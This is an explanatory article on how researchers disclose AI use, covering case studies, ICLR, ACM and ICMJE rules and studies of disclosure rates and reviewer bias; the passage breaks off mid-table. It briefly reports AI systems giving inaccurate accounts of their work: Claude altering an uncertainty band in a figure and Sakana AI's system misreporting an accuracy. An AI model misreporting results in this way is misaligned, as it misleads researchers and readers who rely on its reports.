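Hashimoto and Tomai used AI assistants to check the agents' work and help write the paper. They attached a table that separates who carried out each step, who checked it, and what the authors verified themselves. These rows are shortened from it:

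| Step | Carried out by | Additional check | What the authors did themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering five demonstration questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | | Read one answer |
| Tracing the answers back to the records | Claude Opus | GPT-6 Astra | Read a summary |
| Judging 30 randomly chosen findings | Claude | | Read the judgments, but did not compare them with the source records |
| Writing the code for figures | Mostly Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra | Compared figures with captions, but not with the underlying numbers |
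| Building the supplementary data files | Claude Code | A script and GPT-6 Astra | |
| Drafting the text | Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra | Read all of it |

A blank in the last column means that the authors did not verify the step. Few authors admit this so plainly, and one error shows why it is useful. Efficiency can be recorded as Z, in units of 1/kelvin, or as zT, the unitless product of Z and temperature. For one sample at 231 kelvin, the agents had stored a Z of 0.00266 as if it were zT. The correct zT is about 0.61 (0.00266 × 231). Claude missed the error when it traced the five answers. GPT-6 Astra found it by retracing one of them without seeing Claude's results, and a wider search then found the same mistake in 6 of the 12 analyses that predicted zT. The authors list one answer as having been read, and the faulty answer was a different one.

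Correcting the mistake barely changed the models' overall accuracy, but in one analysis it cut the advantage of nanostructured iron silicide over the bulk material from 69% to 36%. So a reader who wants to use a particular comparison needs to know who checked it, and a general assurance about the paper does not help.

Sánchez, whose disclosure is less detailed, tests how well AI models answer questions about financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with those files mixed in with others. Claude models helped with the software, analysis and writing. Sánchez states that human verification is only partial and warns readers not to assume that a person has signed off every statement. A ledger links each number to a file, and a program confirmed that they match, but independent human sign-off was still pending.

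That program could not check whether the scores themselves made sense. Every number already matched its file when Sánchez audited the grading and found that 2 of the 41 questions were defective. Without those questions, the data clearly supported a drop in accuracy for only two of the six models, instead of four.

In the third case, the disclosure was false. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examined a book of 366 daily anecdotes that language models had drafted about Renze's own life. It reports that 354 of the anecdotes (96.7%) failed verification against independent records. An earlier version of the paper's disclosure said that only humans had assigned the verdicts, but Claude-based agents had assigned them, and Renze had personally ruled on only four critical items. An external review caught the false claim, and she corrected it in the paper.

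The correction changes the meaning of the headline figure, which is one AI system's judgment of what others wrote. Two other AI raters each checked a sample of 60 days, and their verdicts on whether an anecdote passed matched the original rater's in 95% and 98% of cases. This agreement makes the figure more credible, but Renze points out that models that agree can share an error. An AI model drafted the paper's prose, though Renze does not specify who wrote the false sentence. Readers of the earlier version would have had no reason to doubt that sentence.

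The thermoelectrics table is the most useful of the three to a reader, but it also makes its authors look the least thorough. If editors reject papers for blank cells, researchers will soon fill in cells that should be left blank.

### The same project, disclosed twice

Suppose a team uses an agent to study whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments at a clinic. The team could write:

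> We used generative AI to assist with data cleaning, coding, analysis and writing. The authors reviewed all AI-generated content and take full responsibility for the paper.

Or it could write:

> Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code from 2 to 9 November, cleaned 12,400 appointment records, wrote the analysis code and drafted the methods and results. We chose the question and the outcome. The agent proposed dropping patients who moved house during the study, but R. Khan kept them because the reminders could still have reached them. The agent tried four statistical models, and the appendix gives all four results. Khan compared 200 randomly chosen records with the clinic's originals and found no errors, then reran the code from the raw data and reproduced the numbers in the main table. T. Moreau opened all 38 references and confirmed that each supports the sentence citing it. Nobody read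 the code for the supplementary figures. The session logs, without patient details, and Khan's marked-up sample are in the project repository. Khan is responsible for the analysis and Moreau for the text.

The first version would fit almost any paper, but the second lets a reader work out how much the checking proves. If 1.5% of the cleaned records were wrong, the chance of drawing 200 correct ones in a row would be 0.985^200, or about 5%. Khan's result is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or some 186 of the 12,400 records, and a higher rate is unlikely. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives this upper limit for any sample without errors.) The second version is also riskier to fake, since anyone could ask Khan for the marked-up sample.

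Real disclosure statements often describe the AI's work in detail but not how people checked it. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists 18 kinds of AI use, from proposing hypotheses to formatting references, but gives only a general assurance that the authors reviewed all of it. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports tasks together with their checks. For example, a model extracted study designs and statistics from published papers, and people compared every extracted value with its source.

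### Records that others can inspect

Readers have to take the authors' word for a disclosure statement, however specific it is. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that authors keep a record of their AI use and package it like data or code. The record would contain the model and its settings, the prompts, the outputs, and the edits people made afterwards. A one-page "inspection card" would summarise it for readers.

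Some of this material is confidential, so the proposal relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. Authors can publish the hash and keep the file private. If an editor later asks for the file, the editor can recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed. Binkyte and colleagues demonstrated the method on a literature review that a small language model drafted from human notes. They present the work as a position paper and have not tested whether such records catch false disclosures.

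A log would settle some disputes that a disclosure statement cannot. Complete logs of the session that produced the verdicts in Renze's case would have shown that an AI assigned them, but she reports that no log of that session exists on her machine. A hash proves only that a file has not changed, so authors could still leave out an embarrassing session or start the record after the failed attempts, unless software captured everything automatically from the beginning.

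Volume is another obstacle. The thermoelectrics agents left 4,632 files and 4,589 messages from a single series of analyses. Hashimoto and Tomai found that too much to check by hand, so they gave much of the checking to AI. Few reviewers would do better without a particular claim to follow up. Sánchez's ledger is more practical here because it links a number to a single file.

Logs provide the weakest evidence about what people did. The example card from Binkyte and colleagues lists the model's temperature setting and the hash of its input, but under "Human Oversight" it only states that the authors verified all claims and references. A prompt log cannot confirm that. Evidence of a human check has to come from the check itself, such as a dated list of the records someone compared, with the discrepancies marked.

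## ICLR: from a general duty to disclose to a task-by-task statement

Agents4Science was a small conference, and ACORN is voluntary. ICLR received about 19,500 submissions for 2026, so it needs a disclosure rule that works even for authors with little interest in disclosure. For 2026, it told authors to disclose any use of a language model and left the wording to them. For 2027, it made the disclosure a required section of the paper and listed the tasks that belong in it.

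### The rule for 2026

Under two policies ICLR announced in August 2025, authors had to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form, and were responsible for whatever the model produced. If a model produced an entire piece of research, ICLR still required a human author "for accountability".

The organisers based both policies on the conference's existing Code of Ethics. Under the code, researchers must acknowledge all contributions, which supports the duty to disclose, and must not deliberately make false claims. The organisers read the second rule as covering a model's errors. This reading goes beyond the rule's wording, because an author who overlooks an invented result has not deliberately misled anyone. But it does prevent authors from blaming the model, since ICLR treats a substantial falsehood from a model as the authors' own violation and can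 desk-reject the paper (reject it without full review).

The duty to disclose "any use" covered everything from a corrected comma to a whole set of experiments. ICLR did not specify what a disclosure statement should contain.

### What researchers expected and what authors wrote

Most conferences were no more specific. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Twenty-nine of those policies borrowed closely from one of the big scholarly societies, whose rules had barely changed since early 2023. None of the societies told authors which details to give.

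Mohapatra and Pruthi then asked 109 computer science researchers when disclosure is necessary. The respondents rated 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always disclose). They rated each task three times: with no mention of human involvement, with a person doing most of the work and checking the AI closely, and with the AI doing most of it under loose supervision.

Respondents gave an average rating of 2.95, close to the middle of the scale. Loose supervision raised it by 0.49 points and close supervision lowered it by 0.44. This difference of 0.93 points is nearly as large as the gap in ratings between generating synthetic data, the highest-rated task, and writing code.

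Mohapatra and Pruthi collected 13,867 disclosure statements from ICLR 2026 and EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. Statements appeared in 64% of ICLR submissions and 40% of accepted EMNLP papers. The two rates are hard to compare because one covers all submissions and the other only accepted papers, and because EMNLP authors could disclose by filling in a checklist. A language model sorted the statements by task. Its labels agreed well but not perfectly with those of human annotators, so the smallest percentages below are the least certain.

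| Task given to AI | How necessary is disclosure? (1–5) | Share of ICLR 2026 statements that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% |
| Editing the text for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% |

Authors mostly disclosed the AI uses that readers cared about least. They may not have hidden other uses, since many papers use AI to polish sentences but few may have used it to generate data.

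The 36% of ICLR 2026 submissions without a statement may have involved no AI, or their authors may have ignored the rule. Leysen and colleagues read 160 statements from the following year, when the section was compulsory, and found none that reported using no AI. Even allowing for a year's growth in AI use, many of the 2026 submissions without a statement probably involved AI too.

Most survey respondents (71%) wanted authors to declare responsibility for the AI's work, but 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP statements contained no such declaration. Mohapatra and Pruthi find this concerning. The omission has little practical effect at ICLR, though, because the conference holds authors responsible whether or not they declare it.

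A complete disclosure can tell a reader very little. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, researchers describe how a model polished the text, deny that it had any part in the ideas or experiments, and accept full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected that the submissions shared authors, but this was not the case. An AI-text detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. Some of the 95 descriptions may well be accurate, but a reader cannot tell which.

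### The list for 2027

For papers due in September 2026, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* contains a list of 28 tasks. Authors must disclose AI use for 12 of them, and ICLR recommends disclosure for the other 16. Sorted by the part of the research they belong to, the tasks are:

| Part of the research | Disclosure required | Disclosure recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and literature | Proposing or refining hypotheses; helping to develop theoretical models or conceptual frameworks | Finding topics or gaps; brainstorming; searching for information; finding and summarising literature |
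| Mathematics | Formulating claims; supplying critical ingredients of a proof; helping to write proofs | |
| Experiments | Designing or commenting on methods or experiments; implementing methods | Suggesting experimental parameters; creating or editing code; creating artifacts |
| Data and analysis | Generating synthetic data; cleaning and reformatting data; qualitative analysis; interpreting results | Writing survey questions; transcribing recordings; creating or changing figures |
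| Text | Translation | Drafting; editing; formatting references; suggesting a structure, title or keywords |

The section does not count towards the page limit. ICLR supplies sample wording that is almost identical to a template Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed. Authors fill in which of the required tasks they used AI for, which they did without it, and which do not apply to their paper. They then add any of the recommended tasks, state "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work", explain how they reviewed it, and take responsibility for the final content. They may use their own format instead.

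The list of tasks done without AI improves on the 2026 rule. Under that rule, if authors had an agent design their experiments and didn't disclose it, nobody could tell whether they had broken the rule or misunderstood it. To hide this under the model wording, they would have to state falsely that they had not used AI for experimental design.

Statements have become more informative, though the new form may not be the only reason. In 2026, only 16% of statements mentioned code. Of the statements from 2027 that Leysen and colleagues read, 61% reported more than help with writing. Coding agents also improved a great deal during that year, so some of the increase must reflect changes in how authors used AI.

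### Where the borders fall

ICLR requires authors to disclose AI use in implementing a method but only recommends disclosing it for writing code, even though implementing a method often consists of writing code. Authors must report that an agent wrote the training procedure for a new method, but if it wrote the script that scores the trained model, they could reasonably count this as "create or edit software code" and not disclose it. A mistake in the scoring script can change the main result just as much as a mistake in the method.

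Neither column lists running experiments or analysing numerical data, two of the main things research agents do. Authors can report them under "implement methods" or "interpret results", and some described agent-run experiments, but others could read the list literally. Suppose a team designs and programs a new method by hand. An agent then writes the evaluation script, runs it 200 times, computes the averages, draws the figures and drafts the paper, while the team interprets the results itself. On a literal reading, the team doesn't have to disclose any of the agent's work. A second team that used a chatbot to translate its paper from Korean, but did everything else by hand, would have to disclose the translation.

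Some of the faults in earlier cases also arose in tasks for which disclosure is optional. Claude altered Schwartz's uncertainty band while creating a figure, and Sakana AI's system misreported an accuracy while drafting text. The mismatch between that system's formula and its code arose in implementing the method, a task for which disclosure would be required.

ICLR's division largely matches the opinions in the survey. Seven of the 12 required tasks are ones that Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents rated significantly above the median task, and the other five concern mathematics, implementation and interpretation. But the survey measured which tasks people want to know about, and these may not be the tasks where errors occur. The 109 respondents were also fairly inexperienced. Seventy had at most three years of research experience, and about half had reviewed papers for less than a year.

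The respondents did want more disclosure when people supervised the AI loosely, especially in data analysis, where the median rating rose by a full point. ICLR's list ignores supervision. Authors must report a hypothesis developed with a model's help over several weeks, but not an evaluation script that a model wrote and nobody read. Adding "running experiments" and "analysing data" to the required column would fix most of this problem. So would requiring disclosure of any task where the AI did most of the work and nobody checked all of it.

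### What authors have to say about the numbers

ICLR's sample wording requires very little on this point. After the sentence about having reviewed all AI-assisted work, ICLR asks authors to elaborate and gives two examples. In one, the authors searched the literature to check that the model's research ideas were not plagiarised. In the other, two authors tested the code the model had written. Neither example concerns whether the numbers in the paper match the experiments. Testing the code would not catch an error made later, such as a model copying the code's output into the wrong row of a table.

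The rest of the submission does not fill the gap either. In its 2027 author guidelines, ICLR requires the AI statement but only recommends a reproducibility statement. It encourages authors to submit code, but reviewers do not have to look at it. An author can therefore meet every requirement without giving anyone the means to check the paper's numbers.

An author who wanted to could cover the point in a few lines:

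> A script copied every number in the results tables from the log files listed in the appendix. One author recomputed the main comparison from the raw outputs and got the same values. Nobody compared the numbers in the appendix text with the logs.

The last sentence would be the hardest to get from authors, because reviewers read the section while deciding whether to accept the paper.

### How other conferences draw the line

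The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many conference proceedings, has moved in a different direction. ACM (2023) told authors to disclose all content created with generative AI, for instance in the acknowledgements. SIGCSE TS, an ACM conference on computing education, quotes the current version in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. That version no longer requires authors to disclose help with writing, but they must describe in detail, in the methods section, any AI use in the research that bears on the conclusions, such as coding, running simulations, analysing data, validating results and producing charts.

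Authors publishing with ACM would therefore have to report the evaluation script, the 200 runs and the figures in the example above. ACM's rule is better than ICLR's for research done by agents, although it would still miss a wrong number that a model introduced while drafting the text. It could also spread quickly, because 21 of the 35 conferences with disclosure policies link to, mention or quote ACM's policy.

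In *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a general co-chair of the ACM conference RecSys 2027 argues for dropping even the remaining duty to disclose. AI is now built into code editors, spreadsheets and search engines, so authors may not know whether they have used it. And when a chain of agents runs the whole project, "AI was used" is about as informative as "software was used". The co-chair wants authors to publish logs of prompts, code changes, failed runs and discarded results instead.

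This is a good argument against a bare statement that AI was used. It is weaker against a statement that names the tasks and the people who checked them, because the agents' logs would not record that information. The post, which took the co-chair about an hour, ends with a disclosure that an AI wrote most of it.

NeurIPS (2026) asks for less disclosure. Authors describe their use of agents or language models only if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, and they need not mention editing or basic help with code. The word "non-standard" will cause trouble once most laboratories have agents run their experiments. The practice will then be standard, and authors may conclude that they no longer need to mention it, however often the agents make mistakes.

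ICML, the third large machine-learning conference, had no disclosure rule for authors when Mohapatra and Pruthi checked, and its 2026 language-model policy concerns reviewers. But according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, a low-quality AI-generated submission can lead to the desk rejection of every paper by any of its authors, including those who did not know about the problem. The penalty gives the head of a large research group a strong reason to read what the group submits, but it only works if the chairs can recognise such a paper without being told how the authors produced it.

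At the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs EMNLP, authors are responsible for all content. ACL (2024) did not require disclosure of tools that only help with proofreading. For other uses, Mohapatra and Pruthi report, the duty to disclose depends on how novel the generated text or ideas are. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the society's conferences, has guaranteed a review only to submissions with a qualified contributor, who must vouch that the paper is ready for a leading conference. Unlike disclosure alone, this rule makes a named person answer for the paper before it is reviewed.

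### Whether candour costs authors

These disclosure rules all assume that an honest statement will not count against a sound paper. If it does, authors who understate the AI's role will do better than those who describe it accurately. This may be a problem, because Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments, mostly outside science, that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI.

Results for scientific abstracts are more favourable. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 readers with a background in machine learning and gave them abstracts of papers from before ChatGPT. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, one edited by a small language model, and one the model wrote from the rest of the paper. About half the readers knew which version they were reading. The others had to guess, and they were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared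 with the 33% expected by chance.

Readers rated their agreement with statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" from −2 to +2. The average trust scores were:

| Version of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness about AI's role raised trust, even for abstracts the model had written. The table supports this for the first two versions, but the third gained only 0.03 points. The third version scored highest among readers who had to guess and lowest among those who knew. With so few readers, these differences are uncertain.

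When the readers also chose a favourite among the three versions, 55% of those who knew which was which chose the edited one, while those who had to guess showed no clear preference. So disclosing AI editing did no harm here and may have helped. But the readers were judging the prose of an abstract, and people had done the research behind every paper, so the study doesn't show how readers would have reacted to learning that an AI had run the experiments.

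Leysen and colleagues tested that kind of disclosure on AI reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the text of the AI-use section, producing up to nine versions of each paper. The statements ranged from no AI use to AI having done everything. Six AI reviewers rated the versions twice each on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, for a total of 23,652 reviews. Because the rest of each paper stayed the same, a consistent difference in ratings had to come from the statement.

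Compared with "no AI", disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. The average changes ranged from a drop of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.13. Stating that AI had done all the work lowered every reviewer's ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points.

The agent statement fell in between. It said that AI tools had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, "with the authors reviewing each step". Three of the six reviewers marked papers down significantly for this:

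- Gemini 4 Argon lowered its rating by 0.48 points when it gave only a rating, and by 0.32 when it wrote a review first.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its rating by 0.19 and 0.13 points in the same two settings.
- Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each possible rating, lowered its most likely rating by 0.11 points.

Even drops this small on a ten-point scale can get a paper rejected, because conferences accept only the top of the ranking, where many papers are nearly tied. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer accepts the best 27.4% of papers. They added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time while all the others still reported no AI. Some papers would be rejected on a second review even without the statement, because two reviews never match exactly. The statement led to the rejection of a further 8 to 18% of the accepted papers, depending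 on the reviewer and on whether it wrote a review first.

Real conferences use several reviewers and a human chair, so the actual effect is probably smaller. It should also shrink as more authors disclose agent work. The experiment used one wording for each level, and of the statements that reported AI use, only "AI did everything" did not say that the authors accepted responsibility. Some of the largest penalties may come from that omission. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement changes human reviewers' ratings.

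Leysen and colleagues call the drop in ratings a bias because the reviewers lowered them without checking anything. They have the stronger case, although a reviewer who cannot inspect the code has some reason to trust the results less, since papers produced mainly by AI have contained serious errors that were invisible in the PDF. A lower rating penalises authors who checked every step as much as those who checked nothing, and it gives both a reason to write that AI "assisted" with the experiments. A reviewer with doubts could ask for the code and logs instead, which would hurt only the careless authors.

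Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the statement but hide it from AI reviewers. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose something similar for language help, since disclosing a translation can reveal that the authors are not native English speakers. ICLR requires that disclosure in otherwise anonymous papers.

A conference could withhold the statement from the people and programs that score the paper, so that candor doesn't lower the authors' scores. It could still show the statement to the area chair, who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision, because somebody has to know when to ask for the code. The chair could then request logs for agent-run experiments before accepting the paper.

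## Medical and general journals: the 2026 ICMJE rules and what authors do

Each journal sets its own rules, but medical journals have something close to a shared set in the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The committee added a section on AI in January 2026. Most leading journals now require authors to disclose AI use, but very few published papers contain a disclosure.

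ICMJE is a small working group of editors that meets once a year. Its members are 14 journals, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and two organizations, the US National Library of Medicine and the World Association of Medical Editors. Many other journals claim to follow its recommendations. ICMJE used to list these journals, but in April 2025 it decided to stop because many did not follow the recommendations and it could not check whether they did.

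### What Section V asks of authors and editors

The new Section V covers authors, reviewers and editors. It repeats some material from other parts of the document because some readers look up only the section they need, as the annotated text of ICMJE (2026) explains. Nearly all of the section's instructions use the word "should".

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says journals should ask at submission whether authors used AI to produce the work. Authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* says to disclose help with writing in the acknowledgments, and the use of AI to collect data, analyse them or generate figures in the methods section. If authors used AI to conduct the study, ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* asks for enough detail to replicate the approach, including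 the tool, its version and the prompts "where applicable".

This covers much of what ICLR's list leaves optional. Authors following ICMJE would describe an agent's scoring script, test runs and figures in the methods. The request for prompts suits a single question to a chatbot better than an agent's work. The agents in the thermoelectrics project left thousands of messages, and ICMJE gives no guidance on which ones a reader would need.

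Authors should also check that the AI's output is accurate, that neither text nor images are plagiarised, and that quoted material is properly cited. They should look up every reference in the original or in a database such as PubMed, and be able to attest that it supports the sentence citing it. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. But ICMJE does not ask them to report how they did these checks, so authors can follow the recommendations without telling readers whether anyone compared the paper's numbers with the data.

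ICMJE's reason for excluding AI from authorship is the one editors gave in 2023, that a program cannot be responsible for the work. An author has to meet four criteria:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the study, or to the data or their analysis
- drafting the paper or revising it critically
- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work

The fourth criterion requires an author to ensure that somebody investigates and resolves questions about any part of the paper, but the author need not be able to answer every question alone.

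ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors about AI use and to remember that some will conceal it even when asked, but it gives no method for detecting concealment. It considers AI spell-checking generally acceptable and tells editors to judge AI-generated content in context. Editors should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that cannot guarantee confidentiality unless the authors have given permission, and they should tell authors if the journal uses AI for copy-editing. Failure to disclose AI use may require a correction and, in some circumstances, may count as misconduct.

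### Access to the data

The same update added a passage on data to the recommendations' clinical trials section. According to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, every author should be able to review the data behind the results. When academics work with a company or another partner outside academia, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Editors may ask which authors had access to the data and which took part in the analysis.

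The passage makes most sense as protection against a sponsor that keeps the data and gives its academic partners only the results. An AI agent can put authors in a similar position, without anyone intending it, when it opens the patient records, drops some, recodes others, fits a model and returns a table. The authors may have the records on their own server and still know only what is in the table. If an editor asked who took part in the analysis, they might have to say that none of them did.

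The editor's question is more useful than the general rule because authors who never opened the file still had the ability to review it. The thermoelectrics case shows why actual review matters: the authors had all the records, but the wrong efficiency values were discovered only when a second AI model traced an answer back to them. The passage appears under clinical trials, so it is unclear whether it applies to other research, even though an agent could just as easily analyse existing hospital records.

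### How journals differ

ICMJE's members also write their own rules on AI. Routledge and the PLOS Medicine Staff Editors (2026) announced that journal's latest changes on December 2, 2026, in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies of 5,114 highly cited journals from all fields as they stood in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable policy on authors' use of AI for writing, 27 banned such use, and 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, three of the largest publishers, all have rules on acceptable use, disclosure and responsibility.

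Journals differ more over which uses are too small to mention. American Family Physician's *Guidance for Authors on Disclosing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers any use, while Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) covers only significant use. At JMIR Publications, which specialises in digital health, Leung's *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (2026) advises disclosing when in doubt. The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) also limits how much an AI may contribute, which the legal scholar Akira Kato criticises in *Generating the New World* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

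| Journal or publisher | What authors disclose | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any AI used to produce the work, in the cover letter and the paper | Tool, version and prompts if AI helped conduct the study |
| *American Family Physician* | Any use in research or writing, and how they applied it | Editors reject manuscripts with fabricated references |
| JMIR Publications | What each tool did, in the methods if it generated, processed or analysed data | Authors remain accountable for all materials |
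| Oxford University Press | Significant use, but not minimal uses such as language checking | Authors verify AI content and take care with confidential material |
| *Science* | Help with writing, declared clearly at submission | Allowed since a policy change in 2023 that followed an outright ban |
| EJIL | Use of generative AI | The authors' intellectual contribution must clearly outweigh the AI's |

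ICMJE and JMIR have the most useful rules for research done by agents, because they have authors report AI-run analysis in the methods section, where reviewers look for mistakes. Leung also wants authors to say who verified the results, which ICMJE does not ask for.

Under EJIL's rule, a submission fails if the AI's contribution would have earned a human co-authorship, which would exclude much of this research. Schwartz's physics paper would fail by his own account, since he wanted to list Claude as a co-author. Kato objects that scholars disagree about when even a human research assistant deserves co-authorship, so an outsider who never saw the work can hardly apply the test to a model. This objection is strongest in borderline cases. Few people would struggle to apply the test when an agent has done all the calculations and written the text. In such cases, the dispute is whether a journal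 should reject a sound paper on that ground.

### Whether the policies changed what authors do

He and Bu (*PNAS*, 2026) studied whether these policies had any effect. They collected about 5.2 million papers that the 5,114 journals published between January 2021 and June 2025, and estimated how much of the abstracts AI had written.

He and Bu estimated the share of AI text in abstracts mainly from adjectives, because language models use certain adjectives more often than people do. Suppose "pivotal" makes up 1 in 1,000 adjectives in abstracts by people and 11 in 1,000 in abstracts by a model. If it makes up 3 in 1,000 in a new batch of abstracts, a mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text would explain it, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. He and Bu did this for all adjectives at once, choosing the mixture that made the observed frequencies most likely. The method estimates the share for a large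 group of papers but cannot identify which papers used AI. Three other detection methods showed a similar trend.

The estimated share of AI text rose steeply from 2023. Monthly growth was about the same in journals with and without a policy, and He and Bu found no significant difference between them. Growth was faster in the physical sciences and among authors from countries where English is not the main language.

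This finding alone doesn't show that the policies failed. Almost all journals that require disclosure also permit AI help with writing and editing, so there was no reason to expect their policies to reduce it. He and Bu also didn't have the date of each policy, and many of the papers may have appeared before their journal had a policy.

To find out how often authors disclose AI help with writing, He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers. A program looked for words such as "ChatGPT" near words such as "assist", and a language model then checked whether the passage was a disclosure. Of the 75,172 papers that had appeared since 2023, only 76 had one, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, when the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times as high.

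The true disclosure rate could be somewhat higher. The count covers the methods and acknowledgments sections, but many journals put the disclosure statement in a separate section before the references. Others collect it in a cover letter or submission form, which readers never see. The count also leaves out authors who disclosed using AI only to analyse data. But the ratio of 40 to 1 compares a share of text with a share of papers. If many papers each contain a little AI text, the ratio understates the proportion of AI users who did not disclose.

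Authors disclose AI use more often when asked directly. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters, which found that 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals disclosed AI use. At ICLR, which asked on the submission form and required a statement in the paper, the figure for 2026 was 64%. The fields and years differ, so the form cannot account for the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to support ICMJE's advice that journals ask every author.

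He and Bu think the slow rise may mean that policies are leading some researchers to declare their AI use, but their data give this little support. Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of the journals had one. That is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference, unless journals with policies publish a much smaller share of the papers.

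### Why authors keep quiet

In Oxford University Press's survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what to disclose, although support for disclosure was strong. One respondent, citing uncertainty about the rules, wrote, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable". Only 36% recorded their AI use while they worked, so most of the others would have trouble supplying the versions and prompts that ICMJE wants.

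Another 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work. An experiment by Niszczota and Conway, which Mirończuk (2026) discusses in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, suggests the worry is reasonable, at least with regard to the public. They asked 402 people in the United States about a researcher who delegated part of a project to a language model or a PhD student. Participants trusted the researcher less, and expected less accurate work, when the model did that part. They had no information about how the researcher had checked the output, and scientists might judge differently.

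He and Bu describe authors' reluctance to disclose AI use as a "cautious approach". In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn, a research literacy specialist at the University of Louisville, calls nondisclosure a lie and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. That comparison is fair to an author who knows the rule and stays silent, but not to one who had a model fix some grammar and sincerely thought this too minor to count.

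Glynn would remove that excuse by ending exemptions for "light editing", since nobody can tell where light editing stops. This would make the rule clearer, but ICLR's experience suggests it would mostly produce more statements about grammar. A journal could instead keep the exemption and ask every author a separate question about data, code, analysis and figures. This question would be easier to answer, because authors usually know whether a model wrote their statistical code even when they are unsure whether a rewritten paragraph counts as light editing.

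### Disclosure and grounds for a claim

An author can disclose AI use truthfully and completely without understanding the result. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability*, a 2026 preprint based on 80 recent articles, argues that the rules have mostly produced symbolic transparency. Mirończuk describes more exactly what is missing. He calls it authorial warrant, meaning an author's ability to understand, justify and defend a particular claim.

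Journals hold authors responsible for what they publish, but an author can take real responsibility for a claim only with access to the reasons behind it. An author can satisfy the disclosure rule without that access, because a disclosure records only where a model was used and perhaps how the authors say they checked it.

Mirończuk doesn't apply this to every use of AI. Formatting and language editing are normally routine because they don't change the substance. Delegation becomes "cognitive" when the author uses the model's output to decide which hypothesis, method, source or interpretation to accept. The same task can be routine or cognitive. Using a model to collect possible references is routine if the author then assesses each one, but cognitive if the author relies on the model to select the ones that matter.

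Cognitive delegation is permissible if the author evaluates the output in a way that suits the task. For code and analysis, Mirończuk suggests reviewing the code, running tests and comparing results with reference data. Authors don't need to be able to produce the work from scratch, but they must be able to reconstruct the reasoning and defend the claim without offering the model's output as sufficient justification.

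Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, also objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work, so that others can check those choices. Mirończuk is warier of paperwork, because an author who would misreport AI use could also falsely confirm having followed good practice. He trusts live questioning more, as in a thesis defence, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it for this purpose.

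### A physician who cannot read the code

Suppose a physician runs a trial of a treatment meant to keep patients from returning to hospital within 30 days, with 200 patients assigned to the treatment and 200 to usual care. An AI agent writes the statistical code, which she cannot follow, and reports that the treatment lowered readmissions by four percentage points. She discloses the tool, its version and the prompts.

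The study lost touch with 40 patients in the treatment group and 10 in the other. One line of the code counts all of them as not readmitted.

| How the analysis treats lost patients | New treatment | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
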